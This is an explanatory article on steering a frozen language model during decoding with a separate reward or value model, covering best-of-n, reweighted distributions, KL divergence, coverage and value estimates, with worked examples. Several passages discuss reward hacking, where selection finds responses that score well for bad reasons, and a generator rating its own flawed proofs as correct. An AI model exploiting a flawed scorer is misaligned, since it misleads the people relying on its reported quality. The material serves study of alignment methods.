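# Steering a language model with a separate value model during decoding

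## The setting: a frozen generator and a separate guide

Guided decoding steers a language model while it generates text. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In guided decoding, a second model scores possible continuations, and the scores influence which ones end up in the answer. The weights of the first model, the generator, do not change (weights are the numerical parameters set in training). The second model, the guide, is often much smaller and is trained separately to estimate a desired quality of the answer, such as politeness, safety or correctness.

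Developers can pursue the same end by retraining the generator. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) sorts the established methods into these two families: reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which changes the model's weights, and inference-time alignment, which selects or steers responses during inference, when the trained model is in use.

### From probabilities to text

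A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists (together, the prefix), the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

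π0(y | x) = π0(y₁ | x) · π0(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π0(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Here π0 stands for the generator and T for the number of tokens in the response.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a note to my upstairs neighbour about the noise at night" and the response so far is "Hello, could you please". In this example, only three next tokens have any real chance: "stop" with probability 0.5, "try" with 0.3 and "keep" with 0.2.

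Decoding turns these probabilities into a choice of token. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) describes the standard rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it always writes "stop"; over longer stretches it tends to produce repetitive text. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it would write "stop" with probability 0.625 and "try" with probability 0.375. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. A threshold of 0.7 also keeps "stop" and "try" here, but it would keep only "stop" if that token had a probability of 0.9.

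All these rules work from the generator's own probabilities, so a generator that leans towards curt notes will mostly produce curt notes under any of them. Rashid points out that no such rule can correct a model whose outputs do not match what people want. Correcting such a model requires information from another source.

### Turning comparisons into a score

There is no known formula for how good a note to a neighbour is, so researchers learn one from people's choices. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Their public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. They then took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the number tended to be higher for the summary the labeller had picked. The result is a reward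 model, written r, which scores a complete response.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose the reward model scores a friendly note 1.5 and a curt one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the friendly note is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. That loss is 0.31 for the friendly note and 1.31 for the curt one, so choices that were assigned a low probability change the weights more. If eight labellers in ten favoured the friendly note, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

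The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

Such a score is hard to trust fully because people themselves disagree. In the same project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1%.

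Reducing preferences to one number also raises a more basic concern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the approach partly to economics, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* names the result it relies on, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1947. Under that theorem, a single utility function can represent anyone's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. According to the lecture, human preferences obey essentially none of them. They drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce that ordering. It is therefore safer to treat a reward model's output as a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality people actually want.

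### In the weights or beside the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the preference into the model's weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then collect comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also penalizes drift from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. This last stage took Stiennon and colleagues roughly 320 GPU-days for a generator with 6.7 billion parameters.

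Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much training has changed the model's probability of producing it: β · log[π(y | x) / π0(y | x)], where π is the model in training, π0 its frozen starting point and β a constant. Using this score in the Bradley-Terry formula turns training into an ordinary classification problem. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a larger adjustment when the scores rank the pair wrongly. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on the response quality of existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

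A guide instead keeps the preference in a separate component that runs alongside the model whenever it generates text. In Rashid's scheme, the same input goes to a frozen base model and a much smaller control model, and a decision rule combines their outputs. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) needs only the generator's output probabilities, so a user can swap in a larger generator as long as it splits text into the same tokens. The generator still limits the result, since a guide that picks among five rude notes can only return a rude one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this dependence on the base model's ability to produce good candidates as a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods.

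Both routes trade a higher score against departure from the original generator, and the usual measure of that departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: take the responses that the new distribution π produces, compute for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average. As a formula,

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if π gives probability to something that π0 rules out. Swapping π and π0 generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. RLHF amounts to maximising the average reward minus β times this divergence. Papers on guided decoding often express the same trade-off with a guidance strength λ = 1/β, so a larger λ gives the guide's score more weight against the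 generator's probabilities.

### Where a guide can step in

The note to the neighbour offers three places to intervene.

The finest level of guidance is the single token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of such rules. The weighted score is added to the logarithm of the generator's probability, which is the same as multiplying the probability by exp(λ · score), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the generator gives "stop", "try" and "keep" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the guide scores "stop" at 0 and the other two at 1. With λ = 1, the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 0.54, which rescale to 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is 0.11 nats. With λ = 3, "stop" drops to 0.05 and the divergence rises to 0.50. As λ grows further, the divergence approaches but never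 exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because the probability of "stop" approaches zero and the ratio between "try" and "keep" doesn't change.

These amounts add up over a response, so fifty tokens shifted by 0.11 nats each total 5.5 nats. For comparison, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) restrict their comparisons in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* to values below 10 because they expect significant signs of overfitting beyond that.

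A guide can also score blocks of several tokens. The generator writes a few alternative continuations, the guide scores each, and the program keeps the best one and repeats from there. Mudgal and colleagues illustrate this with four continuations of four tokens each. For the note, these might be "stop stamping around upstairs", "keep the music down", "try to be quieter" and "learn some basic manners". In this version, the generator writes each block unaided, and the guide doesn't change the probabilities of individual tokens.

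The generator can also write several complete notes without guidance, and the guide then scores them and picks the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n, and an ordinary reward model is enough for it.

In the token and block versions, the guide has to score an unfinished note. "Could you please stop" looks curt, but it may continue "by for a cup of tea, so that we can talk about the evenings". The guide therefore has to predict how good the finished note will be, because a score for the words so far is of limited use. A guide trained to make this prediction is called a value model, written V.

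### Origins

Steering of this kind predates chatbots. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2017 and 2018 that reweighted words with topic lists or classifiers, which often made the text less fluent. Its own method used attribute classifiers, some with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the generator, to push the internal activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, towards a topic or a sentiment. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) guided a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters with a language model of 345 million, which compared the next-token probabilities for wanted and unwanted text. Yang and Klein instead used a classifier that predicts from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will have the attribute. In their example, a formality classifier makes the generator write "prefer" instead of "want".

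Reranking with a learned reward model developed over the same period. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest reward score, to compare reward models with an older automatic metric. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the same approach in mathematics from 2021, where a model trained to recognise correct solutions ranked the candidates. Yang and Klein's classifier was already a value model, since it predicted whether the finished text would have a given attribute. Work from 2023 onward made similar predictions for other goals. One system in Wu's survey estimates the chance that a half-finished chain of reasoning will end in the right answer, and Mudgal and colleagues trained a general value model for a frozen generator and applied it by token and by block.

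The usefulness of such a guide depends on three questions, which the early systems already raise. The first is how much a weak guide can help a generator whose answers it cannot fully judge. The guide of Krause and colleagues had less than a quarter of its generator's parameters and still controlled the tone of the text, but tone is easy to recognise. The second is how badly a guide can be exploited and what limits the damage, since a procedure that searches for high scores will also find responses that score well for bad reasons. The third is how much guidance slows generation with the models and answer lengths people use now. In the *GeDi* experiments, the generator took 0.060 seconds per token unguided, 0.095 with the small guide, and 3.116 with the 2019 activation-pushing method.

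## Choosing among complete responses: the reweighted distribution and best-of-n

Guidance is easiest to analyse when the guide scores complete responses, because it then has nothing to predict. Suppose the generator can write only three notes to the upstairs neighbour. It writes a curt one with probability 0.70, a neutral one with probability 0.25 and a friendly one with probability 0.05, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Always returning the friendly note would give the highest score, but it would also put the output 3 nats away from the generator. The objective behind RLHF sets a price on that departure. With the prompt left out to keep the notation short, it reads

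J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π0)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats RLHF, DPO and controlled decoding as attempts to solve this same problem. The problem's solution is therefore a target for both retraining and guided decoding.

### The best possible trade-off

To find the solution, multiply the objective by λ and write out the KL divergence:

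λJ(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [λr(y) − log(π(y)/π0(y))] = Σ_y π(y) · log[π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / π(y)]

The quantities π0(y) exp(λr(y)) are not probabilities yet, because they do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z

Now replace π0(y) exp(λr(y)) in the objective with Z · π*(y):

λJ(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*, the reweighted distribution. Any other π falls short of the maximum by KL(π ‖ π*)/λ.

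With λ = 1, the three notes get weights of 0.70 · e⁰ = 0.70, 0.25 · e¹ = 0.68 and 0.05 · e² = 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The friendly note is now about four times as likely as before, but the curt one is still the most likely because the generator gave it a probability of 0.70.

Reweighting multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(λ · difference in reward), so it doesn't matter that the reward model has no natural zero. As λ approaches zero, the distribution approaches the generator's own, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the highest-scoring response that the generator can produce. A response with zero probability under the generator still has zero probability at any λ.

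Sampling from π* is much harder than writing it down. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one token from π* would require summing over every possible continuation of the prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just 20 tokens, so practical methods have to approximate π*.

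### Best-of-n and its distance from the generator

The simplest approximation is best-of-n, which draws n complete responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. For the three notes and n = 4, the result is curt only if all four draws are curt, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24. It is curt or neutral if no draw is friendly, which has probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81, so it is neutral with probability 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57. The remaining probability, 0.19, is that the result is friendly.

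| Distribution | Curt | Neutral | Friendly | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Reweighted, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Reweighted, λ = 1.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The distributions in the last two rows are equally far from the generator, but the reweighted distribution scores slightly higher. Best-of-4 returns the neutral note too often and the friendly one too rarely.

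Nobody can list all the responses that a real model might write, so researchers usually estimate the divergence of best-of-n with a formula:

KL(best-of-n ‖ π0) ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

One way to derive the formula is to give each response a rank u, the share of the generator's output that scores below it. If scores never tie and every response has negligible probability, the generator's ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the highest rank has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · log u under this new density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

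| n | log n − (n − 1)/n (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate is how often the chosen response outscores a fresh one from the generator. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the fresh response are all drawn the same way, so the fresh one has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the top score.

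The divergence grows very slowly with n. Best-of-n needs about 665 draws to reach the 5.5 nats in the earlier example, which had fifty guided tokens. With a hundred guided tokens, it would need about 163,000 draws, which is one reason to select among shorter blocks instead of whole responses.

Stiennon and colleagues, and many researchers after them, treated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 0 and 1. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better outcome almost every time, and the true divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula rises without limit. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the three notes, though by less, giving 0.64 when the true value is 0.46.

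Equality requires conditions that no language model strictly meets. Mroueh (2024) proves it in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for an infinite set of responses whose rewards vary continuously and never tie. For a finite set without ties, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely response. If that response has 100 tokens, each with a typical probability of one half, δ is about 10⁻³⁰, and the formula is practically exact for any feasible n. The formula fails for one-word answers, and it can also fail for long ones if the guide only marks responses as pass or fail, because most scores then tie. If passing responses have a total probability of p, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), however many samples the program draws.

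### Why best-of-n comes close, and a softer version

The rank calculation also explains why best-of-n performs so well despite being crude. The density n · uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1) · log u), which is a reweighted distribution with log u in place of the reward and n − 1 as the guidance strength. Best-of-n therefore solves the original objective exactly for a guide that scores each response by the logarithm of its rank. Near the top of the ranking, log u is almost the same as u − 1, so the two methods hardly differ when rewards are spread evenly over their range. At an average rank of 0.8, best-of-4 diverges from the base model by 0.64 nats and the reweighted distribution by 0.62.

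Unlike best-of-n, the reweighted distribution depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If the friendly note scored 20 instead of 2, its rank would be the same, so best-of-4 would still return it 19% of the time. The reweighted distribution with λ = 1 would return it almost always.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a more general argument for a simplified source that draws each symbol independently. As responses get longer and n grows exponentially with their length, best-of-n approaches the solution of the KL-constrained problem. In an example with three symbols, the match was close even for modest lengths and values of n. Tokens in real text depend on the ones before them, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) revisits the question for sources with this kind of dependence. Mudgal and colleagues also had a practical reason to rely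 on the result, having observed that best-of-n often gives a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence in experiments than methods that optimise the objective directly.

For small n, the match can be poor. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) works through an example with three responses, much like the notes, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Plain best-of-n stays visibly below the best trade-off in that example until n reaches about 50. The paper's remedy is to draw n responses and pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr). If four draws yield three curt notes and one neutral one, plain best-of-4 returns the neutral note. The soft version with λ = 1 gives the notes weights of 1, 1, 1 and 2.72, so it returns the neutral one 48% of the time. As λ increases from near zero to very large values, the method goes from reproducing the generator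 to reproducing plain best-of-n.

As n grows at a fixed λ, soft best-of-n converges to the reweighted distribution. With λ = 1 and only four draws, it returns the three notes with probabilities of 0.51, 0.37 and 0.12, compared with 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 under the reweighted distribution. Only 19% of such batches contain the friendly note, and soft best-of-n cannot return it from the rest. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most log(1 + c/n), where c is the variance of exp(λr) divided by its squared mean. Here c is 0.73, so a hundred draws bring the divergence below 0.01 nats.

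Stronger guidance needs far more draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's general bound on the divergence with n draws is sinh²(λ/2)/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats therefore takes 14 draws at λ = 2 and about 55,000 at λ = 10. The bound covers the worst case, so a particular prompt may need fewer.

Khalaf and colleagues approximate the reweighted distribution by running best-of-n with a random n, drawn each time as one plus a Poisson variable. The Poisson mean is the only parameter to set. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence from the generator is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the reweighted distribution with the same average reward.

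### Coverage

All of these procedures depend on the generator to write something good in the first place. If a good response has probability p, then n independent draws miss it every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so they contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1, ten draws succeed 65% of the time and 44 draws succeed 99% of the time. For p = 0.0001, ten draws succeed 0.1% of the time, 1,000 draws succeed 9.5% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000 draws. Researchers call the probability that a generator already gives to good responses its coverage. Best-of-n works well for a prompt with p = 0.1, but a prompt with p = 0.0001 needs a better generator or a guide that intervenes before the response is complete.

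Each extra draw also helps less than the one before. If each draw succeeds with probability 0.1, the first raises the chance of at least one success by 10 percentage points, the tenth by 3.9 and the thirtieth by 0.5.

Poor coverage is common in models that have learned only to continue text. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model often continues a question instead of answering it, which makes repeated independent sampling wasteful. Their method starts from the best of four responses, then repeatedly cuts the current response at a random point, has the generator write a new ending and compares the two scores. A higher-scoring version always replaces the old one, and a lower-scoring version replaces it with probability exp(λ · (new score − old score)). The unknown sum Z cancels in this comparison, and with enough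 steps the procedure samples from the reweighted distribution. A promising opening can also carry over from one attempt to the next. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 under ordinary decoding to 44.5.

Coverage limits quality even when computing power is free. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by comparing the generator with a better distribution π_good that one would like to match:

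C = Σ_y π_good(y) · [π_good(y) / π0(y)]

Suppose π_good keeps only the generator's good responses, which have total probability p. Then C = 1/p, so a large C means poor coverage. Let ε² be the guide's mean squared error on the generator's responses. For any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there are cases where the method's average true reward is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) below π_good's.

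For the same typical error of ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. If one in 10,000 responses is good, a guide can be completely wrong about the good ones and still have an average squared error of only 0.0001. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the guide is accurate on the responses that matter most here.

### Having a good candidate and recognising it

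Coverage ensures that the batch contains a good response, but the guide still has to identify it. Suppose a guide passes every correct response and 5% of the wrong ones, and the program picks at random among those that pass. With p = 0.1, correct responses make up 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.05), or 69%, of all that pass, and drawing more responses cannot raise accuracy above that. With p = 0.0001, the limit for the same guide is 0.2%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the general point that extra samples bring diminishing gains in coverage, and that verification determines how much of that coverage becomes accuracy.

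Recent guides for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, show how hard it can be to recognize a good response. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a language model's scores for five attempts at each of 36 command-line tasks. Every task had both successes and failures, yet 139 of the 180 scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the top two candidates was 0.049. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so narrow gaps do no harm by themselves, but they make it easier for noise to change which candidate ranks first. In 14 of the 36 tasks, the top two were less than 0.02 apart. For soft best-of-n with λ = 1, a gap of 0.049 would make the higher-scored candidate only 5% more likely to be chosen than the other.

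A guide that checks each response in more detail can make better use of extra samples from the same generator. *FineVerify* (2026) studied agents that search for answers to difficult questions, with up to 16 attempts per question. As the number of attempts grew, methods that gave each attempt an overall score improved at first, then levelled off or improved slowly. Majority voting hardly improved because many attempts reached plausible but wrong answers. Checking each attempt against smaller sub-questions, with evidence for each, kept raising accuracy, which reached 67.5% with 12 attempts.

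When the guide overrates particular bad responses, accuracy can fall instead of levelling off. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n eventually loses quality as n grows.

### Documented use by AI laboratories

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports a test of this kind of selection with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Using compute equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them, Claude scored 84.8%. The gains continued past the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic also plotted how often at least one attempt was right, which measures coverage and does not require recognising the correct attempt. This was research at the time, and the released model did not offer parallel sampling.

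Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* described a similar procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code, and used an "internal scoring model" to choose among the rest. This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%. The tests and the scoring model both contributed to the increase, but Anthropic did not report how much each added.

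Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a more elaborate version for mathematical proofs. They began with 64 proofs per problem and had the model write 64 assessments of each. They kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, had the model improve them using the assessments, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the guide was not a separate network. But the team had trained it specifically to check proofs, after finding that the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a dedicated verifier could easily find flaws.

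OpenAI has also sold parallel computation as a product setting. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute. This is weaker evidence for best-of-n than Anthropic's account, because a system can also combine parallel attempts by voting or merging them into a new answer.

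## What a value model estimates about an unfinished response

After "Could you please", the tokens "stop" and "try" can each lead to many endings, some friendly and some rude, and the generator gives each ending a probability. A reward model can score every finished note, but those scores alone don't rank the two tokens. Each token has a distribution of possible final rewards, which the guide has to reduce to one number. Researchers do this in two ways and call both results "value".

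### Two quantities with one name

Write s for the prefix, and let the generator finish the response from there without guidance. The simpler quantity is the average reward over all the endings:

V_avg(s) = E[r | s]

The alternative exponentiates the reward before averaging and takes the logarithm afterwards:

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λr) | s]

V_soft and V_avg both equal r for a complete response, because there is only one ending left. They are also equal for any prefix whose endings all have the same reward. Otherwise V_soft is higher. For small λ, the gap is about λ/2 times the variance of the reward across endings, so for the same average reward, V_soft is higher when the rewards vary more. As λ grows, V_soft approaches the highest reward that any ending can still get, while V_avg doesn't depend on λ.

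### The exact next-token rule

V_soft is the quantity that the reweighted distribution π* calls for, and the proof takes only a few lines. To find the probability that a response from π* begins with s, add up π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z over every response y that begins that way. Each π0(y) is the generator's probability of s times its probability of the ending, so the sum is

π*(s) = π0(s) · E[exp(λr) | s] / Z = π0(s) · exp(λV_soft(s)) / Z

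The same formula holds for sz, the prefix s followed by the token z. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of z after s:

π*(z | s) = π0(z | s) · exp(λV_soft(sz)) / exp(λV_soft(s))

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can multiply each token's probability by exp(λV_soft(sz)), rescale the results to sum to 1, and sample a token. If it does this at every position, the intermediate values cancel, and the complete response has the intended probability, π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z.

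Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) derive the rule as a sampling result in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach it through reinforcement learning in *Q♯* and credit it to work going back to 2018. The rule is hard to apply because it requires an expectation over an astronomical number of endings. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that computing this true value is typically intractable, so practical systems train a model to approximate it.

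### Two tokens, two answers

Suppose tokens a and b are equally likely to come next, and λ = 1. Token a always leads to a reward of 1. Token b leads to a reward of 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to 0.

The average reward is 1 for a and 0.8 for b. With these averages, the multipliers are e¹ = 2.72 for a and e^0.8 = 2.23 for b, so b gets a probability of 2.23 / (2.72 + 2.23), or about 0.45. Under the exact rule, a's multiplier is still 2.72, but b's is 0.2 · e⁴ + 0.8 · e⁰ = 11.72, which raises b's probability to about 0.81.

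The two rules disagree because V_avg is calculated as if guidance stops after this token, while V_soft accounts for the fact that it continues. Without further guidance, b leads to the ending worth 4 only one time in five. With guidance, the reweighted distribution after b raises the chance of that ending from 0.20 to 0.93. The average reward from b is then 3.73, at a KL divergence of 1.27 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 2.46, which is V_soft for b. In general, V_soft is the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence that can still be reached from the prefix.

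| Rule for the next token | Probability of b | Chance of ending with reward 4 | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| V_avg | 0.45 | 0.42 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| V_soft | 0.81 | 0.76 | 3.21 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

V_avg still improves a good deal on the generator, because both rules treat the last choice the same way. They differ only in the choice between a and b.

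### What Controlled Decoding optimises

Mudgal and colleagues define value as V_avg. Their objective for each token is λ times the expected gain in V_avg from changing the next-token distribution, minus the KL divergence of the new distribution from the generator's. The derivation of the reweighted distribution also applies here, with V_avg in place of the reward, so the solution multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV_avg(sz)). Controlled Decoding solves this objective exactly but does not solve the whole-response objective. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that the token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO.

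Increasing the guidance strength does not make the V_avg rule match the exact rule. In the two-token example with λ = 10, the V_avg rule picks token a 88% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.36, less than it earned with λ = 1. The exact rule earns almost 4. Zhou and colleagues prove the general point with a similar pair of branches, one worth 0.1 for certain and the other worth 1 with probability 0.05. As λ grows, Controlled Decoding ends up always getting 0.1, while the exact rule ends up always getting 1.

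With pass-or-fail rewards, such as a correct or incorrect answer, the two definitions rank tokens the same way but differ in how strongly they favor the better one. If a prefix leads to success with probability p, then V_avg is p, and V_soft rises with p. Take λ = 10 and two equally likely tokens with success chances of 0.5 and 0.1. The exact rule makes the better token 5 times as likely as the other, while the V_avg rule makes it 55 times as likely. For chances of 0.02 and 0.01, the exact rule makes the better token 2.0 times as likely, and the V_avg rule only 1.1 times. So V_avg favors the better token too strongly when success is already likely, and too weakly when success is unlikely and guidance would help most.

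Yang and Klein's early classifier avoids this mismatch by multiplying a token's probability by p itself. This is the exact rule for sampling from the generator's texts that have the wanted attribute. It is also the limit of the V_soft rule as λ goes to infinity.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two definitions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They used λ = 10 and a 1-billion-parameter guide for 8-billion-parameter Llama generators.

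| Generator and test | Accuracy unguided | Accuracy with V_avg | Accuracy with V_soft | KL with V_avg | KL with V_soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than with the V_avg guide, but the KL divergence fell by more than half in every case. This fits the arithmetic above, in which V_avg exaggerates differences between promising tokens. But *Q♯* also changes how the guide learns, so the definition of value may not explain the whole improvement.

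On one of their tasks, the choice of definition made no practical difference. The generator had to write a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given goal. After ordinary training, it picked an arm at random and followed it to the end, so with five arms it was right one time in five. Both kinds of guide raised accuracy to nearly 100%. In this task the first step determines the outcome, so all of a candidate's endings earn the same reward and V_avg equals V_soft.

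### When the high score may be wrong

All this assumes that the reward of 4 is correct. If it is a scoring error and the true reward of that ending is 0, the average true reward is 0.50 for the generator alone, 0.55 for the V_avg rule and only 0.19 for the exact rule. The exact rule does worst because it sends three in four responses to the overrated ending.

On average true reward alone, the exact rule beats V_avg if the score of 4 is right more than about 27% of the time. But the exact rule also moves the output twice as far from the generator, as measured by KL divergence. If we also penalize this divergence, the score has to be right about 76% of the time for the exact rule to do better.

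Rare errors in the reward model are a worse problem for V_soft than for V_avg. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 endings after token b earn a reward of 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives the remaining one a 10. V_avg for b is 0.01, which is harmless. V_soft is 3.14, because the exponential makes the one wrong score outweigh the other 999 combined, and this is enough to give b a probability of 0.89 against a token that reliably earns 1.

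This may sometimes be a reason to use V_avg in practice, but V_avg is a crude way to be cautious. It discounts unlikely endings that deserve their high scores just as heavily as those scored high by mistake. It also gives no protection at the final choice, because once the response has reached b, either rule raises the probability of the ending scored 4 from 0.20 to 0.93. If there is an even chance that the 4 should be a 0, it is better to correct the reward to the average, 2. The exact rule then gives b a probability of 0.46, almost the same as V_avg gave it with the uncorrected score.

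Usually nobody knows how likely such an error is. When a guide predicts whether a proof will pass a reliable checker, unlikely successes are worth pursuing, and V_soft is the natural choice. With a learned score for politeness, a surprisingly high reward is more suspect, so a developer has good reason to use V_avg, a smaller λ, or a cap on the reward. A guide that learns the full distribution of final rewards supports all of these options. Zhou and colleagues train theirs this way, and it works for any λ without retraining. For token b, a prediction of "4 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0" gives both V_avg = 0.8 and V_soft = 2.46.

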